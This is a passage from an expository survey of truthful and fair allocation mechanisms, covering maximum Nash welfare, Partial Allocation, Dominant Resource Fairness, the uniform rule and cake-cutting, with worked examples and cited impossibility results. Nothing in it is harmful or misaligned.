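Babaioff and colleagues' proof covers every possible lie. If a liar had claimed only the goods in her bundle that she really wants, she would have received exactly those. Adding the other goods she wants makes her report honest and cannot reduce the number of goods she receives. Honesty therefore gives her at least as many wanted goods as the lie.

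The order of the agents must not depend on their reports. Suppose three agents want the same two goods, and ties favour whoever asks for fewer goods. The third agent gets nothing if everyone is honest, but gets a good by pretending to want only one.

Leaving unwanted goods unallocated is just as important. If the rule had given e to David anyway, he could have gotten three goods by hiding that he wanted e. Halpern and colleagues proved that no version of maximum Nash welfare that allocates every good is truthful for two agents and six goods. For that case, a computer search found a different rule that allocates every good and is truthful, EF1 and Pareto-optimal. Halpern and colleagues left open whether such a rule exists for seven or more goods.

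The mechanism gives every agent at least her MMS. It is also envy-free up to any good (EFX), which is stronger than EF1 because envy disappears whichever good we remove from the envied bundle. Halpern and colleagues showed that no group can misreport under this mechanism in a way that benefits all its members.

Randomization removes the advantage of coming first. Halpern and colleagues choose probabilities that maximize the product of the expected values, which are 2.5 each for Carla and David, and implement them as a lottery over maximum Nash welfare allocations. The lottery is envy-free ex ante and EF1 ex post, and no coalition can raise the expected value of all its members by misreporting. Babaioff and colleagues instead draw the order of the agents at random. Their lottery is universally truthful, so it also suits risk-averse agents, and each draw is as fair as the deterministic mechanism.

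### Why this rule and not another

Allocations that do not maximize Nash welfare can also be EF1 and Pareto-optimal. Suppose Carla wants goods 1 to 4 and David wants goods 3 to 8. Maximum Nash welfare gives them four each. Giving Carla only goods 1 and 2 and David the other six would also be Pareto-optimal. It would be envy-free too, because Carla wants only two of David's goods and already has two she wants.

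Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, proved that, for any number of agents, only maximum Nash welfare meets five conditions:

- It is EF1.
- It is truthful.
- It is neutral.
- It allocates every good that somebody wants and no others.
- If an agent stops wanting a good she does not receive, the allocation stays the same.

The last two conditions together imply Pareto optimality. To see how the conditions rule out giving Carla only two goods, suppose she claimed to want all eight. She would get goods 1 and 2, which David doesn't want, and EF1 would require at least two more. If she really wanted only goods 1 and 2 and two of the others she got, truthfulness would require the rule to give her all four when she said so. By neutrality, it doesn't matter which two of David's goods she also wants, so she must get four goods in the original example too.

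Brandl and colleagues showed that if any of the five conditions is dropped, other rules satisfy the remaining four. For two agents, the last condition can be replaced by requiring that goods go only to agents who want them and that extra goods never make anyone worse off. For binary valuations, maximum Nash welfare coincides with the leximin rule, which maximizes the smallest value, then the second smallest, and so on, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer maximum Nash welfare to leximin. The theorem also leaves open whether some other fair and truthful rule could allocate unwanted goods.

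### Course seats and museum shifts

A student may want as many suitable courses as possible but can attend only one in each time slot, so a second course in the same slot adds nothing. Her valuation is matroid-rank, which means that each extra good adds 0 or 1 to the value of a bundle, and a good that adds nothing to a bundle still adds nothing after the bundle gains other goods. Babaioff and colleagues give the example of arts students who want to work as many shifts as they can as museum guides, where the museum limits each student to one shift a day and four a week.

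The prioritized egalitarian mechanism remains truthful, Pareto-optimal and EFX for these valuations. It picks an allocation in which the worst-off agent gets as much as possible, the two worst-off together get as much as possible, and so on for groups of every size. Babaioff and colleagues proved that such an allocation always exists. The mechanism breaks ties by a fixed order and never gives an agent a good that adds no value to her bundle.

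Barman and Verma (2021), in *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations*, showed that under the mechanism no coalition can lie in a way that benefits every member, and *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) proved the same for a family of weighted rules. An agent may still be able to help another agent by lying without making herself worse off, and no deterministic Pareto-optimal mechanism can prevent this for matroid-rank valuations.

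The MMS is harder to guarantee than in the binary additive case. The prioritized egalitarian mechanism guarantees each agent only half of her MMS, although *Existence and Computation of Maximin Fair Allocations Under Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2020) proved that a Pareto-optimal allocation giving everyone her full MMS always exists. Barman and Verma showed that no truthful deterministic mechanism can always find such an allocation, unless its results depend on how the goods are numbered.

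With slightly more complicated valuations, truthfulness rules out efficiency as well. Suppose a student can count courses from only one of two programmes, whichever gives her more. Each extra course still adds 0 or 1, but a course that adds 0 may add 1 once she has others from the same programme. Babaioff and colleagues proved that for the class that includes such valuations, no truthful mechanism can always maximize the total value, even if it can use a lottery and need not be fair.

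### When quantity or quality comes first

A valuation is leveled if a bundle with more goods is always better than one with fewer, whatever the goods are. Examples in the literature include university departments dividing offices and coalition parties dividing cabinet seats.

Christodoulou and Christoforidis (2024), in *Fair and Truthful Allocations Under Leveled Valuations*, found that a serial-quota mechanism is fair in this setting if the quotas are as equal as possible and the smaller ones come first. For example, three agents sharing seven goods would take two, two and three. The mechanism is truthful, like other serial-quota mechanisms, and Pareto-optimal because nobody would accept fewer goods.

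It is also EFX. An agent with two goods may envy a later agent with three, but removing any one of the three leaves a pair that she could have taken herself. If she envies an agent with as many goods as she has, removing any good leaves that agent with fewer than she has. Christodoulou and Christoforidis also proved that no other quotas guarantee EFX, and hence that no other truthful, Pareto-optimal, neutral and non-bossy mechanism is EFX.

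When there are three or more goods, no leveled valuation makes one good worth more than all the others together. No agent can therefore control a good, so the earlier impossibility results don't apply. According to a later result that Christodoulou and Christoforidis cite, if the valuations are also additive, each agent gets at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of her MMS, where *k* is the smaller quota. With five agents and 1,000 goods, this guarantee is over 99% of her MMS, compared with 1/498 for the best serial-quota mechanism under general additive valuations.

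Lexicographic preferences are the opposite case, since one better good outweighs any number of worse ones. *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences* (2020) proved that an EFX and Pareto-optimal allocation always exists for them. A serial-quota mechanism can find one truthfully, but its quotas are very unequal. Each agent in turn takes one good, except the last, who takes the rest. With three agents and seven goods, the last agent gets five. The first two don't envy her, because each prefers the good she took to everything she left behind. A later agent may envy an earlier one for taking her favourite, but the earlier agent has only that good, so removing it ends the envy.

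### Two values and three values

Suppose each good is worth either *p* or *q* to an agent, with *p* > *q* > 0. Every good is now worth something to everyone, and maximum Nash welfare is no longer truthful. Bu and Tao give this example:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With honest reports, agent 1 gets a and b, and the product is 4 × 4 = 16. If she falsely reports 2 for c, the rule gives her c as well, since 6 × 3 = 18 is now the largest product. This raises the true value of her bundle from 4 to 5.

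Bu and Tao restore truthfulness with a lottery that gives every agent the same expected number of goods. It first treats values of *p* as 1 and values of *q* as 0, and finds the probabilities that maximize Nash welfare. It then caps each agent at *m*/*n* goods in expectation and allocates every leftover good in the same proportions among the agents below the cap.

In the example, the cap is three goods. Agent 1 gets a and b for certain and has a one-in-four chance of getting each other good, so her expected value is 4 + 1 = 5. If she lies about c, she gets a, b and c, which are also worth 5. In general, each agent's number of goods is fixed, so she can gain only by getting more of the goods she values at *p*. Maximum Nash welfare is truthful for binary valuations, which prevents this in the first step, and the fixed proportions prevent it in the last step.

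The probabilities are Pareto-optimal ex ante. The probabilistic serial rule could also have produced them, and earlier work had shown how to turn that rule's results into lotteries over EF1 allocations. Bu and Tao conjecture that no deterministic mechanism can do as well.

Adding a third value makes the combination impossible. Bu and Tao's proof uses the values 1, 0.02 and 0. For EF1, 200 goods split into two halves of 100 are enough to prove the impossibility. Suppose a lottery is truthful in expectation, and every draw is EF1 and Pareto-optimal. The table shows what Carla and David must then get on average as their valuations change. The first value in each pair applies to every good in the first half, and the second to every good in the second half.

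| | Carla | David | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Each gets 50 goods from the first half |
| 2 | 1, 0.02 | 1, 0 | Carla gets the second half and at least 48 goods from the first |
| 3 | 0.02, 1 | 1, 0 | Carla again gets at least that much |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.02 | David gets the first half and at least 48 goods from the second |
| 5 | 0.02, 1 | 1, 0.02 | Each gets at most 52 goods from the half they prefer |

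In the second case, Pareto optimality gives Carla the whole second half, which is worth only 2 to her. She could get at least 50 by reporting as in the first case, so she must also get at least 48 goods from the first half. In the third case, she could report as in the second, so she must still get at least 48 goods from the first half, which leaves David with at most 52. The fourth case mirrors the third. In the fifth case, David gets at most 52 goods from the first half, because otherwise he would report his fifth-case valuation in the third case. The same argument applies to Carla, using the fourth case.

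David therefore gets at least 48 goods, on average, from the second half, which he hardly values. In a Pareto-optimal draw, he can't hold one of these while Carla holds a good from the first half, because both would gain by swapping. So whenever he gets anything from the second half, he also gets the entire first half. This must happen in at least 48% of draws. Since he can get at most 52 first-half goods on average, he averages fewer than eight goods in the remaining draws, and Carla gets all the others. Those draws cannot all be EF1. With enough goods, the same argument rules out any weaker version of EF1 that allows a fixed number of additions and removals.

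### Satisfied or not, and chores

*Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations* (Shah and Verma, 2026) studies agents who find each bundle either satisfactory or not. Adding goods can make a satisfactory bundle unsatisfactory, and an agent may be satisfied with an empty bundle. For example, a student might prefer no courses to a dozen.

Their mechanism satisfies as many agents as possible, then minimizes the number of goods those agents hold, and breaks ties by a fixed order of the allocations. It must allocate everything, so unsatisfied agents may receive the leftovers. It is Pareto-optimal, and no coalition can benefit all its members by misreporting. To see why a single agent can't gain by lying, suppose she is unsatisfied when she reports honestly. A lie can't improve the score of any allocation that would really satisfy her, or worsen the score of the allocation chosen under her honest report,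 so the mechanism won't switch to one that satisfies her.

The mechanism is also EF1 if nobody is satisfied with an empty bundle. If an unsatisfied agent would be satisfied with another agent's bundle even with one good removed, the mechanism could have satisfied her instead of that agent, using fewer goods.

Fairness and efficiency can conflict if everyone is satisfied with an empty bundle. Suppose two people must share two tasks, and each is satisfied only if she has none. Pareto optimality requires one person to do both, but removing one task would not end her envy, so the allocation is not EF1. Shah and Verma leave open whether some truthful mechanism is always EF1 for these valuations if it need not be Pareto-optimal.

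Tasks like these are known as chores. For chores with two possible costs, *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) gives a counterpart to Bu and Tao's lottery. Every agent does the same number of chores on average, so only the number of costlier ones she gets matters. The mechanism is truthful in expectation, Pareto-optimal and envy-free ex ante, and EF1 ex post. Mixtures of goods and chores are harder to divide fairly, even when agents are honest. *Fairly Dividing Mixtures of Goods and Chores under Lexicographic Preferences* (2022) shows that an EFX allocation may not exist, even if everyone agrees which items are chores.

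### How well the domains fit real preferences

Binary reports are easy to collect because each person just ticks the goods she wants. They suit museum shifts better than family heirlooms. In the inheritance example, no single one of these domains covers both Ana's and Ben's values. Ben's values of 30, 30, 30 and 10 are leveled, because he prefers any bundle with more items to any bundle with fewer. Ana's are almost lexicographic, because she values the piano more than everything else together.

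A mechanism designed for one of them can be unfair to the other. With equal quotas, Ben might choose first and take the piano and the painting, leaving Ana with 20 points, half her MMS. With the quotas for lexicographic preferences, he might choose first and get only one item, worth 30 points, while Ana gets the other three.

Asking them to tick the items they want doesn't solve the problem, because both want all four. If they tick everything, the prioritized egalitarian mechanism gives them two items each, but it has no information about which items each prefers, so Ana might again end up with items worth 20 to her. If she ticks only the piano and the painting, she gets both, worth 80 to her, and Ben gets items worth 40 to him. If Ben then ticks only the painting and the clock, nobody claims the rug, so it goes to waste.

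Even small differences in value can make truthfulness and efficiency incompatible. Suppose Carla and David each need one of two rooms and slightly prefer the larger. If a mechanism always fills both rooms when it can, a person who might miss the larger one can try to get it by claiming that the smaller is useless to them. If both do this, one room stays empty and almost half the total value is lost. Babaioff and colleagues proved that for nearly binary valuations of this kind, no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than half the maximum total value.

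A truthful lottery exists for additive valuations in which an agent's wanted goods differ very slightly in value. It holds back one or two goods at random and allocates the rest by the prioritized egalitarian mechanism, with the agents in random order. It then offers the held-back goods to the agents in reverse order. An agent who misstates which goods she wants risks losing one of them, and that loss would outweigh any gain from getting slightly better ones. The lottery comes very close to EF1, the full MMS and the maximum total value, but the proof requires the differences to be tiny. With two agents and ten goods, an agent's wanted goods must differ in value by less than 0.05%.

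## Are divisible resources easier to share truthfully?

A mechanism can allocate divisible goods truthfully and fairly without a lottery. Equal division, which gives each of *n* agents 1/*n* of every good, is truthful, proportional and envy-free. But it ignores differences in taste, and no truthful, envy-free mechanism can take full advantage of them. Land and other resources that vary from place to place are harder still, because the obvious ways to divide them equally are not truthful.

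### Why efficiency has to give way

In the earlier example, Carla values all the land at 0.8 and all the water at 0.2, while David values them at 0.6 and 0.4. Equal division gives each of them half their total value. Maximum Nash welfare gives Carla 67% and David 50%, but David can gain by exaggerating how much he values the land. *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* (Barman, Caragiannis and Shyam, 2026) gives a short proof that every envy-free and Pareto-optimal rule is open to this kind of misreporting.

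As before, Pareto optimality allows Carla to get water only if she already has all the land. But David would envy her if she had all the land, so he must get all the water. The only remaining choice is the fraction *t* of the land that goes to Carla. She envies David if *t* is below 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625, and he envies her if *t* is above 1/(2 × 0.6) = 0.833.

Suppose the mechanism chooses *t* = 0.75. If David reports 0.7 for the land instead of 0.6, the upper limit falls to 1/(2 × 0.7) = 0.714, so he gets more land and keeps all the water. He can gain in the same way for any *t* above 0.625 by reporting a value closer to 0.8. If *t* is exactly 0.625, Carla can gain by reporting 0.7 for the land, which raises the lower limit to 0.714. So one of them has a reason to lie whichever *t* the mechanism chooses.

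Any two of truthfulness, envy-freeness and Pareto optimality can be achieved together. Equal division lacks only Pareto optimality, and maximum Nash welfare lacks only truthfulness. A serial dictatorship, in which each agent in turn takes everything she values from what is left, lacks only envy-freeness. Barman and colleagues note that, according to earlier work, a mechanism that is both truthful and Pareto optimal must essentially be a dictatorship of this kind.

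### Withholding part of each bundle

Cole and colleagues accept some waste in order to make honesty optimal. Their Partial Allocation mechanism starts from the proportionally fair allocation, which maximizes the product of the agents' values, and then withholds part of each agent's bundle:

1. Compute the proportionally fair allocation *x* from all the reports.
2. For each agent *i*, compute the proportionally fair allocation *y* that the others would have without her.
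3. Give agent *i* only a fraction *f*ᵢ of every good she receives in *x*, and discard the rest.

The fraction is

*f*ᵢ = Π *v*ⱼ(*x*) / Π *v*ⱼ(*y*),

where both products run over the other agents *j*. It measures how much her presence harms them. If they would do just as well without her, she keeps everything.

In the example, David gets 50% of his total value in the proportionally fair allocation and would get 100% without Carla, so Carla keeps half of her bundle. Carla gets 67% and would get 100% without David, so David keeps two thirds of his. Each ends up with a third of their total value.

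The mechanism is truthful because honest reporting maximizes the value agent *i* receives, *f*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(*x*). Her report does not affect the denominator of *f*ᵢ. The numerator multiplied by *v*ᵢ(*x*) is the product of everyone's values, with her true valuation and the others' reported ones. The proportionally fair allocation maximizes this product if she reports honestly, so lying cannot increase it. For example, when David reports 0.79 for the land, his proportionally fair bundle improves from 50% to 62% of his true total, but he keeps only 51% of it instead of 67%, so he ends up with 31% instead of 33%.

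Withholding goods discourages misreporting, as a payment would. An agent can in effect choose among many bundles by changing her report, but she keeps a different fraction of each, and these fractions make reporting truthfully her best choice. Similarly, in some auctions a buyer pays for the loss she causes to other bidders. The seller can use that money, whereas nobody benefits from the withheld goods. The argument for truthfulness holds for any valuation in which a fraction of a bundle is worth that fraction of the whole bundle's value.

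Every agent gets at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of her proportionally fair value. The proof relies on the fact that switching from a proportionally fair allocation to any other cannot produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. An agent who is removed loses 100%, so the others' gains add up to at most 100%. The product of their values grows most when all *n* − 1 of them gain equally, by a factor of (1 + 1/(*n* − 1))ⁿ⁻¹. That factor is 2 for two agents and rises toward *e* as *n* grows, which gives the 1/*e* guarantee.

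No truthful mechanism can do much better. Cole and colleagues proved that none can guarantee more than (*n* + 1)/(2*n*) of the proportionally fair value, which is 75% for two agents and approaches 50% as the number of agents grows. To see why 80% is impossible for two agents, suppose there are 100 goods. Carla values each at 1, while David values one at 99 and the others at 1. The proportionally fair allocation gives David his favourite and Carla the other 99. A mechanism that guarantees 80% must therefore give Carla, on average, at least about 79% of each of those 99 goods.

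Suppose Carla also has a favourite among those goods, worth 99 to her. She could claim to value everything equally and get about 79% of her favourite along with most of the rest, worth about 156 to her. David could do the same in reverse. For a suitable choice of favourites, a truthful mechanism would therefore have to give them about 156 each when both are honest, which is impossible because the goods are worth at most 296 to them in total, or 148 each.

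The mechanism is envy-free for additive valuations, but it is not proportional because it discards so much. Carla and David would both prefer equal division, which gives each of them 50% of their total value instead of 33%. When many agents share a single good, the mechanism discards up to 63% of it for no benefit. It does better when tastes differ sharply. If Carla put 90% of her value on the land and David put 90% of his on the water, each would get 81%.

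With two agents, the allocator can use either Partial Allocation or equal division, whichever is better. Partial Allocation gives two honest agents the same percentage of their total value, which is the product of the percentages they would each get from the proportionally fair allocation. If the allocator switches to equal division whenever this product is below 50%, an honest agent gets the product or 50%, whichever is larger, and no lie can get her more than that under either rule.

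Waste is also much smaller when many agents compete for each good. Cole and colleagues designed a second truthful mechanism for such cases when valuations are additive. Suppose each agent has a budget of 1 in the market that produces the proportionally fair allocation. If every good costs more than 50, the combined budgets of over 50 agents, the mechanism guarantees each agent more than 98% of her proportionally fair value. Their example is the privatization of 1,491 state firms in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, when over 90% of eligible citizens bought vouchers to bid for shares. *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) instead studies a compromise between truthfulness and high Nash welfare.

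### One good and limited appetites

Some restrictions on preferences remove the need for waste. Suppose three people share 12 units of a single good, and each has an ideal amount, called her peak. She likes an amount less the further it is from her peak in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The peaks are 2, 5 and 8, which total 15, so not everyone can have her peak.

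The uniform rule sets a common upper limit and gives each agent the smaller of her peak and the limit. With a limit of 5, the allotments are 2, 5 and 5, which add up to 12. If the peaks add up to less than 12 and the agents must take everything, the rule sets a common lower limit instead. For peaks of 1, 2 and 5, the lower limit is 3.5, and the allotments are 3.5, 3.5 and 5.

The first two agents in the original example get their peaks and have no reason to lie. The third would like more than 5, but a higher report doesn't change the limit, and a report below 5 would get her less. Rationing in proportion to the reports would give her a reason to lie. With honest reports, everyone would get 80% of their peak, so she would get 6.4. If she claimed to want 13, everyone would get 60% of what they reported, and she would get 7.8.

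The uniform rule is also Pareto-optimal, since nobody gets more than her peak while someone else gets less than his. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that it is the only truthful and Pareto-optimal rule that is also anonymous, meaning that it doesn't matter which agent submits which report. The theorem covers continuous preferences, and Weymark (1999), in *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible*, extended it to any larger set of single-peaked preferences.

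An agent who asks for exactly a third of the good always gets it under the uniform rule, so nobody can do worse than under equal division. But *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness* (Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa, 2025) notes that when agents have ideal amounts of several goods, no truthful and Pareto-optimal rule can guarantee each agent an outcome at least as good as her entitlement.

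Preferences over a single good need not be single-peaked. *On fair division of a homogeneous good* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2014) describes two people who share 2 gigabytes of storage. One has a 1-gigabyte file, the other has a 2-gigabyte file, and a partly stored file is useless. Splitting the space equally helps only the first person. Giving all the space to one of them at random lets each store their file half the time.

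Feige and Tennenholtz define a person's fair share as the average value each person could get if everyone had her needs. This is 1 stored file for the first person and 1/2 for the second. The allocator can split the space equally with probability 1/3 and otherwise give it all to one person chosen at random. The first person's file then fits with probability 2/3 and the second's with probability 1/3, so each gets two thirds of their fair share in expectation. For *n* agents with any needs, a truthful lottery guarantees each at least *n*/(2*n* − 1) of their fair share, and no mechanism, truthful or not, can guarantee more.

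### Resources needed in fixed proportions

A computing job may need two processors for every gigabyte of memory, so extra memory is useless without more processors. Ghodsi and colleagues introduced Dominant Resource Fairness in 2011 for preferences of this kind, which are called Leontief. A user's dominant resource is the one she needs most of, as a fraction of the total supply. The rule gives every user the same fraction of her dominant resource, as large as the supply allows, along with the other resources she needs to use it.

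Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, give an example with three users:

| | Needs, processors : memory | Processors received | Memory received |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 : 2 | 5/11 | 2/11 |
| User 2 | 5 : 1 | 5/11 | 1/11 |
| User 3 | 1 : 5 | 1/11 | 5/11 |

Each user gets 5/11 of her dominant resource, which is more than the third she would get from equal division. No user envies another, because the other's bundle contains at most 5/11 of the resource she needs most. All the processors are allocated, so nobody can get more without taking processors from someone else.

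The rule is truthful as well as envy-free and Pareto-optimal. The proof assumes that every user needs at least a little of every resource. If a user's lie lowers the common fraction or leaves it unchanged, she gets no more of her true dominant resource than before, so she can't run more jobs. If the lie raises the common fraction, everyone else gets more of the resource that runs out when she tells the truth. That leaves less of it for her, so she runs fewer jobs.

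This is consistent with the impossibility result for land and water, because that result depends on agents who would accept less of one good in exchange for more of another, and users who need goods in fixed proportions would never make that trade.

Dominant Resource Fairness can produce much less total value than is possible, if we measure each user's value as a fraction of what she could do with all the resources. Suppose 99 users need almost nothing but processors, and one needs almost nothing but memory. The rule gives each user about 1/99 of the resource she mainly needs, so nearly all the memory goes unused. Giving it to the last user would take almost nothing from the others and nearly double the total value. With *m* resources, the rule's total can be lower than the maximum by a factor of up to *m*.

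Lou and Luo measured how much of this loss is unavoidable when a mechanism must be truthful. Their benchmark was the highest total value of any allocation that is envy-free and at least as good for everyone as equal division. For two resources and *n* people, they found a truthful mechanism that keeps all the fairness properties and comes within a factor of 1 + 1/*n* of this benchmark, so the loss almost disappears in large groups. The best earlier mechanism could fall short by a factor of about 1.27. The new mechanism also stayed close to the benchmark in tests based on Google computing data.

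With three or more resources, no such improvement is possible. Every truthful mechanism that always gives users at least as much as equal division can lose a factor of *m*, just like Dominant Resource Fairness. Lotteries don't help if every draw must meet this condition. Fithian, Niazadeh and Nuti independently proved the deterministic result for three resources. Both teams used AI to help develop their proofs.

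### When the reports define the goods

Land, advertising space and machine time can be divided at any point. Researchers call dividing such a resource cake-cutting, and describe an agent's valuation by how much she values each point. A valuation is piecewise-constant if the resource can be split into a finite number of stretches so that she values every metre within a stretch equally. It is piecewise-uniform if, in addition, she values every metre she wants equally and the rest at zero.

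Bu, Song and Tao (2021) point out in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that if a mechanism treats each stretch as a separate good and divides it equally, an agent can redefine the goods by lying, because the boundaries between stretches come from the reports. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting*. Suppose the mechanism cuts a 100-metre strip wherever someone's reported value changes, and gives Carla the left half of each stretch and David the right half. Carla wants only the first 50 metres, and David wants the whole strip. If Carla is honest, there are two stretches, and she gets 25 metres that she wants and 25 that she doesn't. If she claims to want the whole strip, there is only one stretch, and she gets all 50 metres that she wants.

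Chen and colleagues found a truthful mechanism for piecewise-uniform valuations that is also envy-free, proportional and Pareto-optimal. For every group of agents, it computes the total length that at least one of them wants and divides it by the size of the group. It picks the group with the smallest average, gives each member that much of the land she wants, and repeats the procedure with the other agents and the remaining land. Suppose three agents want the first 10, 39 and 60 metres of the strip. The first agent, as a group of one, has the smallest average, so she gets her 10 metres. The other two share the next 50 metres equally. Nobody wants the last 40 metres, so the mechanism discards them.

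With two agents, the mechanism makes the lengths they receive as equal as possible. If Carla falsely claims 10 metres that nobody wants, she gets those metres and up to 5 metres less of the land both agents want. If she hides 10 metres that only she wants, she loses them and gains at most 5 metres of the land both want. According to *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, later work showed that the mechanism is equivalent to maximum Nash welfare and that groups can't profit from lying together either.

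The proof depends on discarding what nobody claims, as it does for indivisible goods that agents either want or don't. Countries that divide disputed territory can't do this, because any unallocated land might cause another dispute. *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, 2018) presents a mechanism for two agents that allocates everything. The agents start at opposite ends of a strip of land and move towards each other, taking land they want at the same speed and jumping over the rest. When they meet, each gets the land that the other jumped over. An agent who hides land she wants therefore loses it to the other, and in the time she saves she can take at most as much land as she lost.

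This mechanism is truthful, envy-free and Pareto-optimal, but the outcome depends on which agent is on the left. If the agent on the left wants only the first 50 metres and the other wants all 100, each gets 50 metres they want. If they switch sides, the one who wants everything gets 75 metres and the other gets 25. Bei and colleagues proved that no truthful and envy-free mechanism that allocates everything can treat the two agents symmetrically. For a resource that nobody wants, such as a stretch of road to clean, they run the same mechanism and then swap the pieces. Ma and colleagues report that a truthful and proportional mechanism now exists for any number of agents dividing such a chore.

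### Why piecewise-constant valuations are different

Chen and colleagues asked whether a deterministic mechanism could be both truthful and fair for piecewise-constant valuations. Bu and colleagues proved that no such mechanism can be both truthful and proportional, even with only two agents who both value every part of the cake.

Their proof follows one mechanism through six cases. The cake has four quarters, A, B, C and D, which depend on what the mechanism itself does in the first and third cases. The table lists the value per metre of each quarter, in order, with *ε* standing for a tiny positive number:

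| | Carla | David | Carla gets | David gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A, B | C, D |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | *ε*, *ε*, 1, 1 | A, B | C, D |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 | *ε*, *ε*, 1, 1 | A, C | B, D |
| 4 | 1, *ε*, 2*ε*, *ε* | *ε*, *ε*, 1, 1 | A, C | B, D |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − *ε*, *ε*, 1, 1 | A, B | C, D |
| 6 | 1, *ε*, 2*ε*, *ε* | 1 − *ε*, *ε*, 1, 1 | ? | ? |

In the first case, proportionality requires that each agent get half the cake. We call Carla's half A and B, and David's half C and D. In the second case, Carla must still get half the length. David could get C and D by reporting what he did in the first case, so he must also get them when he reports honestly.

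In the third case, Carla can't get more than half the length, because otherwise she would submit this report in the second case. To reach her proportional share within that length, she needs at least half of C and D. David cares about little besides C and D, so he needs the other half of them. We call the parts she gets A and C. In the fourth case, the same limit on length applies, and she could get A and C by reporting as in the third. These are her two most valuable quarters, so she must get exactly these. The fifth case works like the second, because C and D are again David's most valuable half and he could get them by lying.

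The sixth case is impossible. Carla could get A and B by reporting as in the fifth case, so she must get nearly all of A, the only quarter she values much. David can't get much more than half of C and D, or he would submit this report in the fourth case, so he also needs about half of A to reach his proportional share.

The result holds even if the mechanism may discard cake, and even if it only has to give each agent 97.5% of her proportional share. It is still unknown whether a truthful mechanism can guarantee some smaller fraction.

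Bu and colleagues also found an exception. A truthful and envy-free mechanism exists if everyone's value rises in the same direction. Advertisers, for example, may disagree about how much better the top of a web page is than the bottom, but they all prefer the top. The first of *n* agents cuts the resource wherever her value changes and takes the 1/*n* at the less valuable end of each stretch. Each later agent does the same with what is left, but divides by the number of agents remaining, including herself. An agent who hides a change in value gets more of the worse end of a stretch, so she has no reason to hide it. The mechanism is not Pareto-optimal, and no truthful mechanism for these valuations can both be Pareto-optimal and guarantee any fixed fraction of the proportional share.

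### A random assignment of equal pieces

A lottery avoids the impossibility result for valuations of any shape. In *Truthful Fair Division*, Mossel and Tamuz (2010) divide the cake into *n* pieces, each worth exactly 1/*n* of the total under every agent's reported valuation, and assign them at random. Such a division always exists. As in the equal-division lotteries for indivisible goods, an agent's expected value is 1/*n* of the total whatever she reports. If she is honest, she gets exactly this value every time, and the allocation is always envy-free. If she lies, she may get more or less, so a cautious agent has a positive reason to be honest.

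Chen and colleagues found the same mechanism independently. No known method finds the pieces for all valuations, but they showed how to find them for valuations that change linearly within each stretch, including piecewise-constant ones.

Mossel and Tamuz added a step to benefit from differences in taste. The mechanism first draws a random division, independently of the reports, and keeps it if each agent's piece is worth more than 1/*n* by her own report. Otherwise it uses the original lottery. A lie can only make the mechanism reject a division the liar prefers to the lottery or accept one that is worse for her than the lottery. If at least two agents have different valuations, everyone's expected value is strictly above 1/*n*, though the gain may be very small if acceptable divisions are rarely drawn.

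No deterministic mechanism can be truthful and also give everyone exactly 1/*n* when all valuations are the same and more than 1/*n* otherwise. Suppose all the agents report the same valuation, but Carla actually wants only the piece she gets. Her lie gets her everything she wants, so a truthful mechanism would have to give her the same piece when she is honest. The others would then have only their original pieces to share, so they could not all get more than 1/*n*, even though the valuations now differ.

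### Reports and questions

All the mechanisms above collect complete valuations at the start. In classical cake-cutting procedures, a mediator instead asks agents a series of questions. The standard Robertson-Webb model allows the mediator to ask an agent how much a given interval is worth to her, or where to cut so that a piece has a given value.

Truthfulness is much harder to achieve in this model. Bu and colleagues cite a proof by Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia that no truthful and envy-free procedure can finish within a bounded number of questions. Brânzei and Miltersen proved that any deterministic truthful procedure sometimes leaves an agent with nothing, and that with two agents it essentially gives the whole cake to one of them.

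One reason for the difference is that agents who answer in turn can base their answers on earlier ones, which Bu and colleagues say gives them much more room for manipulation. Earlier work ruled out division that is both truthful and proportional when agents report one after another and can see the previous reports, even if they report complete piecewise-constant valuations. The mediator also knows less, because a limited number of questions about intervals may not reveal exactly where each agent's interest begins and ends. An allocator who collects complete reports can require them to be piecewise-uniform and read off those points.

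The revelation principle therefore works in only one direction here, and Chen and colleagues' mechanism has no equivalent in the question model.

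## What changes when agents have unequal entitlements?

A larger entitlement lets an agent demand more, but it doesn't change what counts as a profitable lie. Several truthful rules therefore extend to unequal entitlements, as long as nobody can influence the entitlements. Ex post guarantees are harder to extend. A truthful lottery guarantees agents with equal entitlements a sixth of their MMS, but no counterpart is known for unequal entitlements.

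### Fairness in proportion to entitlements

Suppose a will leaves Ana a third of the inheritance and Ben two thirds. As before, Ana values the piano, painting, clock and rug at 60, 20, 12 and 8, and Ben values them at 30, 30, 30 and 10. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, call an allocation weighted envy-free if

*v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ)/*b*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ)/*b*ⱼ

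for all agents *i* and *j*, where *A*ᵢ is agent *i*'s bundle and *b*ᵢ is her entitlement. Ben must therefore value his bundle at least twice as highly as Ana's. Allocation A, which gives Ana the piano and Ben the rest, meets this condition, because Ben values his bundle at 70 and the piano at 30.

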